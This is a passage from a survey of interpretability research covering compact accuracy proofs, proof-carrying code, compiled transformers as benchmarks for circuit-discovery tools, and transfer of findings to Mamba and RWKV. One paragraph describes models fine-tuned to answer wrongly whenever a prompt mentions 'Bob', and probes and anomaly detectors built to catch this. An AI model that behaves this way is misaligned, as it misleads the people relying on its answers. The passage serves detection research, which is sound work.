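One method needs no compiler or exact decompilation. Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLPs, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and then worked out how the networks do it. Each network attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The researchers used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy, with 102 proof strategies.

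The simplest proof is to run a network on all 64⁴ inputs, almost 17 million. A shorter proof uses a property of one-layer transformers of this kind. If the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs with four different numbers. For example, to cover 7 2 5 3, it is enough to check inputs such as 7 2 2 3 and 7 5 5 3, which share its largest and last numbers. Even shorter proofs treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and assume the worst case for whatever this leaves out.

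| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computing than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes only 16 times less computing than the second, and its guarantee drops by another 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy is the same throughout. Some proofs that simplify further guarantee an accuracy of only about 30%.

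Gross and colleagues blame small errors with no apparent pattern. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof that can't explain why has to assume that they add up in the worst way. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula that shows how bad this can get in a deep network. It starts from a crosscoder, which describes all of a model's layers with one shared set of features. If ε is the largest possible error in that description at a given layer, then

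ε at layer l ≤ K × (ε at layer l − 1) + t

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference and t is the new error it introduces. With K = 2 and t = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 after one layer, about 10 after ten layers and over 10 million after thirty. For a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gives a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

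A failed proof can help show where an explanation of a network is wrong. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to 100 networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Using one explanation, the researchers could guarantee nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks, but only 0% for the rest. In many of the failures, they found specific ways the network differed from their explanation. Comparing outputs would not have revealed these differences, so a compact proof is a demanding test of whether a program describes a network faithfully, though only tiny networks have passed it so far.

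### Would code be easier to verify?

These difficulties are one reason to want deployed AI systems that aren't neural networks. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI should run as proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Hardware would run only such code. Neural networks would still learn the algorithms, and other AI systems would then extract them from the weights and rewrite them as code.

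They expect little or no loss of performance from this because "the black box helps for learning, not for execution." Networks are good at learning because gradients show which way to change each weight, while a search through possible programs has no such guide. After training, a network is only one of many ways to carry out a computation.

A LessWrong post from earlier in 2023, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues against hoping for an alternative to neural networks that is easier to interpret. It argues that language models are hard to read because of what they have learned, not because they are made of matrices. Human text covers everything people can discuss, so anything that predicts it as well as GPT-4 must encode an enormous amount about the world. The post predicts that any model this good would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its form. It isn't pessimistic about interpretability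 and cites several successes, but it argues that changing the format won't provide a shortcut.

Translating the four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter into exact code did not make it easier to understand. Only pruning made it easier to understand, and pruning worked because the task is simple.

Tegmark and Omohundro's partial answer is that people don't need to read the code. A person or machine has to find a proof, but checking it can be simple, and they mention a 300-line proof checker. They also argue that a proof must exist for any safe system. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.

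A proof about a network's behavior might be far too long to write down. Running the network on every input would be a proof in principle, but there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. A usable proof has to be much shorter, and in the experiments of Gross and colleagues, shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. Rewriting weights as code doesn't supply that understanding. Human-written programs are easier to verify largely because programmers divide them into functions with separate purposes, and code extracted from a network might have no such divisions.

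A proof also needs a formal specification for the code to meet. Addition has one, and so does the rule that nobody can log in without valid credentials, which is close to an example from Tegmark and Omohundro. They acknowledge that a requirement such as not driving humanity extinct is much harder to state formally. Converting networks to verified code therefore looks realistic for parts with a short, exact job, such as Sah's calculator, but very speculative for a whole language model.

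Another of their proposals avoids translation. An AI system that nobody can read would have to attach a proof of safety to each action it recommends, and a small, trusted program would check the proof before the action goes ahead. This would work equally well for weights and code, but people would still have to define what counts as a safe action.

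## Whether findings carry over from one kind of network to another

Most evidence about the internals of AI systems comes from interpretability tools, not proofs. Researchers have measured whether these tools and their findings carry over from compiled transformers to trained ones, and from transformers to networks without attention.

### Compiled transformers as an answer key

Tracr lets researchers test a tool that explains networks against a known right answer, which nobody has for a trained network. They compile a program, run the tool on the weights and check its explanation against the program. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing probes this way. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's vectors to find out whether they represent some variable. On the x-counter, a probe for `is_x` would be perfectly accurate even at the input, because the input already records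 which token is present. But the program's dimension for `is_x` is empty until the first MLP layer fills it, so a researcher without the program could easily conclude that the network computes the variable earlier than it does.

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues used two Tracr models to test ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which searches for the connections that a network needs for a task. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection, it replaces the value being carried with the value from a different input. If this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection.

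The researchers compared ACDC with two other methods. Subnetwork probing trains a gate for each component, and head importance ranks components by gradients. A method scores 1 if it perfectly separates the connections in the known circuit from the rest, and about 0.5 if it guesses:

| Circuit | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr: the x-counter | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
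| Tracr: reversing a list | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Language model: completing Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Language model: choosing a later year | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Language model: choosing the right name | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

ACDC did worst on the compiled models, which should have been the easy cases. But with zeros as the replacement values, it recovered both compiled circuits perfectly at every threshold. The likely reason is that some connections in a Tracr model, such as those carrying position numbers, have the same values on every input of a given length. Replacing them with values from another input changes nothing, so ACDC deletes connections that the program needs. Zeros remove those values without disturbing Tracr's idle components, which already output zero.

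Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". Compiled models are simpler than trained ones, keep each variable in its own coordinates and fit researchers' existing ideas about transformers. A tool could pass the tests by exploiting any of these properties.

ACDC's results suggest that even failing the test doesn't settle whether a method works on trained models. Lindner and colleagues anticipated this too, since a method might rely on something that trained models have and compiled models lack. But ACDC's high scores on language models are less certain than they look, because they measure agreement with circuits that researchers had found by hand, using similar methods. Some components outside the published GPT-2 circuit for choosing the right name affect the output more than some inside it.

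### Known mechanisms in ordinary-looking weights

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights, so that researchers can test tools on more than a few examples. GPT-4-turbo, then a leading language model, wrote 57 of 101 programs correctly when given 20 examples in its prompt and five attempts at each program. People had to write the rest.

More programs do not make the weights more realistic. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 transformers to follow known mechanisms, 85 of them from Tracr programs (59 from TracrBench) and one from a simplified version of the circuit for choosing the right name. For the x-counter, they would assign `is_x` to an MLP layer and the averaging to a randomly chosen head, and leave the other heads without a role. The training loss has three parts:

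loss = (error in the answer) + (error after swapping an assigned part) + w × (error after swapping an unassigned part)

Each swap is an interchange intervention on a component's output. After a swap in an assigned component, the network should give the same answer as the program with the matching variable swapped, while a swap in an unassigned component should leave the answer unchanged. The weight w was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. An earlier method used only the first two parts, and Gupta and colleagues found that it let unassigned components affect the answer.

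The 16 models in InterpBench's main evaluation passed every swap test on held-out data, and their weights look much more ordinary than Tracr's. For the x-counter, the researchers compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix with that of a normally trained network. The KL divergence was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the InterpBench model. They also measured accuracy after deleting the components that ACDC marked as unnecessary at many different thresholds. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with normally trained networks was 0.57 for Tracr models and 0.80 for InterpBench models.

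But the answer key is not perfect. When the researchers simultaneously replaced all the x-counter's unassigned components with their average outputs, none of its answers were within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and only 84% were within 0.25. Training had swapped unassigned components one at a time, so it did not stop the network from relying on them as a group. For 69 of the models, the researchers changed the training to swap random groups instead.

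Setting components to zero is even more misleading. In the model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, swapping the typical unassigned component changed almost no answers, but setting it to zero changed 75% of them. ACDC got perfect scores on Tracr models using zeros, but with the same setting it would identify the wrong components here, even though the intended program is the same.

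### Do tools rank the same on both?

On InterpBench, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, although earlier tests had shown no clear difference between them. A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did badly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several steps did about as well as ACDC.

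This is only weak evidence that rankings change between compiled and trained models. The earlier tests covered few tasks, only some of them compiled. Gupta and colleagues ran only one method, ACDC, on both versions of the same programs. ACDC scored at least as high on the Tracr version in all but five tasks, so the trained versions are mostly harder. InterpBench may also be unfair to methods that use gradients. Gupta and colleagues found that its models have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models passed every swap test. Ordinary networks may not have such small gradients, so ACDC's lead might not carry over to them.

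### From attention to a running memory

Recurrent networks carry a memory of fixed size forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. Two modern designs, RWKV and Mamba, predict text about as well as transformers of the same size. Mamba is a state-space model, and its memory h changes at each token i according to

hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) ∘ hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ)

where cᵢ combines the current token with the few before it, F_a sets how much of each memory entry to keep, F_b sets what to add, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. To count x's, one entry could have an F_a of 1 and an F_b that is 1 for an x and 0 otherwise. Similar designs are already in use inside mainstream models, including most layers of the Qwen model to which Sah added a calculator.

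Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three interpretability methods developed for transformers on recurrent networks. One was activation steering, which pushes a model towards or away from behaviours such as flattery. They compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, and hardly affected flattery in either. A larger RWKV model responded less strongly than Llama 2 but more consistently. They could also steer the recurrent networks through their memory, which transformers do not have. Steering both the memory and the residual stream worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

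The tuned lens shows what a network would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It applies a trained linear map, plus a constant, to that layer's vector and then uses the network's normal output step. On Mamba and RWKV, as on transformers, these predictions improve steadily with depth. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream, to which every layer in all these networks adds its result. The main difference they found is that Mamba's early layers appear to predict the token the network has just read. This happens because Mamba uses the same table for input and output tokens, and it is unrelated to attention.

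The third experiment is closest to a safety application. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could pick out the right answers to hard Bob questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one simple probe scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM. On both networks, it was close to chance for modular addition and squaring. A detector for unusual internal activity scored 0.82 on Mamba and 0.85 on BTLM.

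Paulo and colleagues did not test methods that trace circuits, which depend much more on how a network moves information.

### Similar features, different neurons

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared what the networks represent. They used Pythia and Mamba models of similar size, trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. After training sparse autoencoders on every layer of both, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity over a million tokens correlated best with each Pythia feature. Two further comparisons showed how much of the mismatch came from the architecture:

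| Features of one Pythia model compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders trained on the same model | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered similarity by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. The true gap is probably a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and had twice as many features to match against. The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. When the researchers compared individual neurons instead, they found almost no similarity between the two architectures.

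Wang and colleagues also examined how Mamba continues a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". Transformers do this with induction heads, which copy in two steps. Mamba has no heads, but a step that mixes neighbouring tokens combines A with B, and the memory of layer 17 carries the pair forward. They conclude that the algorithm is the same. However, a transformer stores the pair at B, while Mamba stores it at the next token, so a researcher who relied on the transformer findings would look one position too early.

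Later studies give a less consistent picture. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature. But they count a pair as aligned if both features fire on more than 35% of the tokens where either fires, and they chose this cutoff after seeing scores of 23% to 41%. Even the best pair disagreed on most of those tokens. Two unrelated features that each fire on 52% of all tokens would score 35% by chance, and they did not compare their results with random pairs.

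*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compares circuits instead. On its measures, Mamba and transformer circuits have a similarity of 0.78 in their activations but only 0.23 in their functions. The low functional similarity fits poorly with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that both architectures use the same algorithm, although they studied one simple circuit and did not quantify the similarity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, says that many techniques do not apply directly to other architectures. For recurrent networks, it is still unclear whether the memory uses superposition and how to trace causes through a long series of updates.

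### Which shared property made the difference

If two systems compute the same function, test scores carry over, but findings about internals may not. Sun and Toneva used the training method from InterpBench to make their list-checking transformers, and found almost no similarity between those that sort and those that count. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows theoretically that transformers that solve a nested-bracket task optimally can have very different attention patterns.

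Differences in internal layout matter most for methods and findings tied to specific components. The tuned lens needs a residual stream but not attention. Findings about particular neurons carry over only between networks whose neurons have matching roles, and the neurons in Pythia and Mamba do not match in this way. A finding about an attention head cannot apply directly to Mamba, which has no attention heads, although Mamba may still implement the algorithm that the head helps carry out.

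Shared training text probably explains much of the similarity between features, but the experiments do not prove this. Wang and colleagues held the text constant, so they filled in only half of this table:

| | Same training text | Different training text |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Different architecture | 0.74 | Not measured |

If the missing values were much lower, the text would matter more than the architecture. Sun and Toneva found low similarity between GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers trained on different text, which is weak evidence for this. But they used a different measure, and the two families also differ in design details such as how they encode positions.

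InterpBench shows the effect of the training process most clearly. A Tracr model and an InterpBench model can compute the same function and follow the same program, but setting components to zero gives sensible results on one but not the other.

### Does the neural-symbolic label predict more?

Labeling networks neural or symbolic doesn't help predict which findings carry over between Pythia and Mamba. Both are neural in every ordinary sense, yet their features match well while their neurons hardly match at all. The label is more useful for compiled models, where it correctly indicates that a tool might behave differently on trained ones. But ordinary trained networks differ from Tracr models in several ways, including their origin, their methods and how many of their weights are zero. Because these differences occur together, we can't determine from the results so far whether the label adds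 any information beyond them.

An experiment could separate them:

1. Choose about 20 tasks that each have two quite different programs, such as sorting and counting.
2. Compile each program into a transformer. Make a second copy with the residual stream rotated, so that it behaves identically but its variables no longer have their own coordinates.
3. Use InterpBench's method to train transformers and recurrent networks to follow the same programs, some on the same inputs and some on different ones.
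4. Study one network and write down what each finding predicts about another, such as which answers will change after a particular swap. Then check the predictions.
5. Try to forecast how well findings carry over, first from the compiled or trained label alone and then from shared function, program, training data and layout. Compare the forecasts on tasks that played no part in fitting them.

The most informative comparison is between pairs of compiled and trained transformers that follow the same program and pairs of trained transformers that follow different programs for the same task. If the label predicts whether findings carry over better than the program does, they should carry over better within the second kind of pair. Sun and Toneva's results suggest the opposite. If adding the label still improved a forecast that already used the other properties, it would capture something they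 miss.

The experiment takes little compute, since most of InterpBench's models took between one and eight hours to train on a single graphics card. Extending it to large language models would be harder, because nobody can write down the program such a model should follow. Researchers could still vary the training text and the architecture, which would at least fill in the missing half of the table above.
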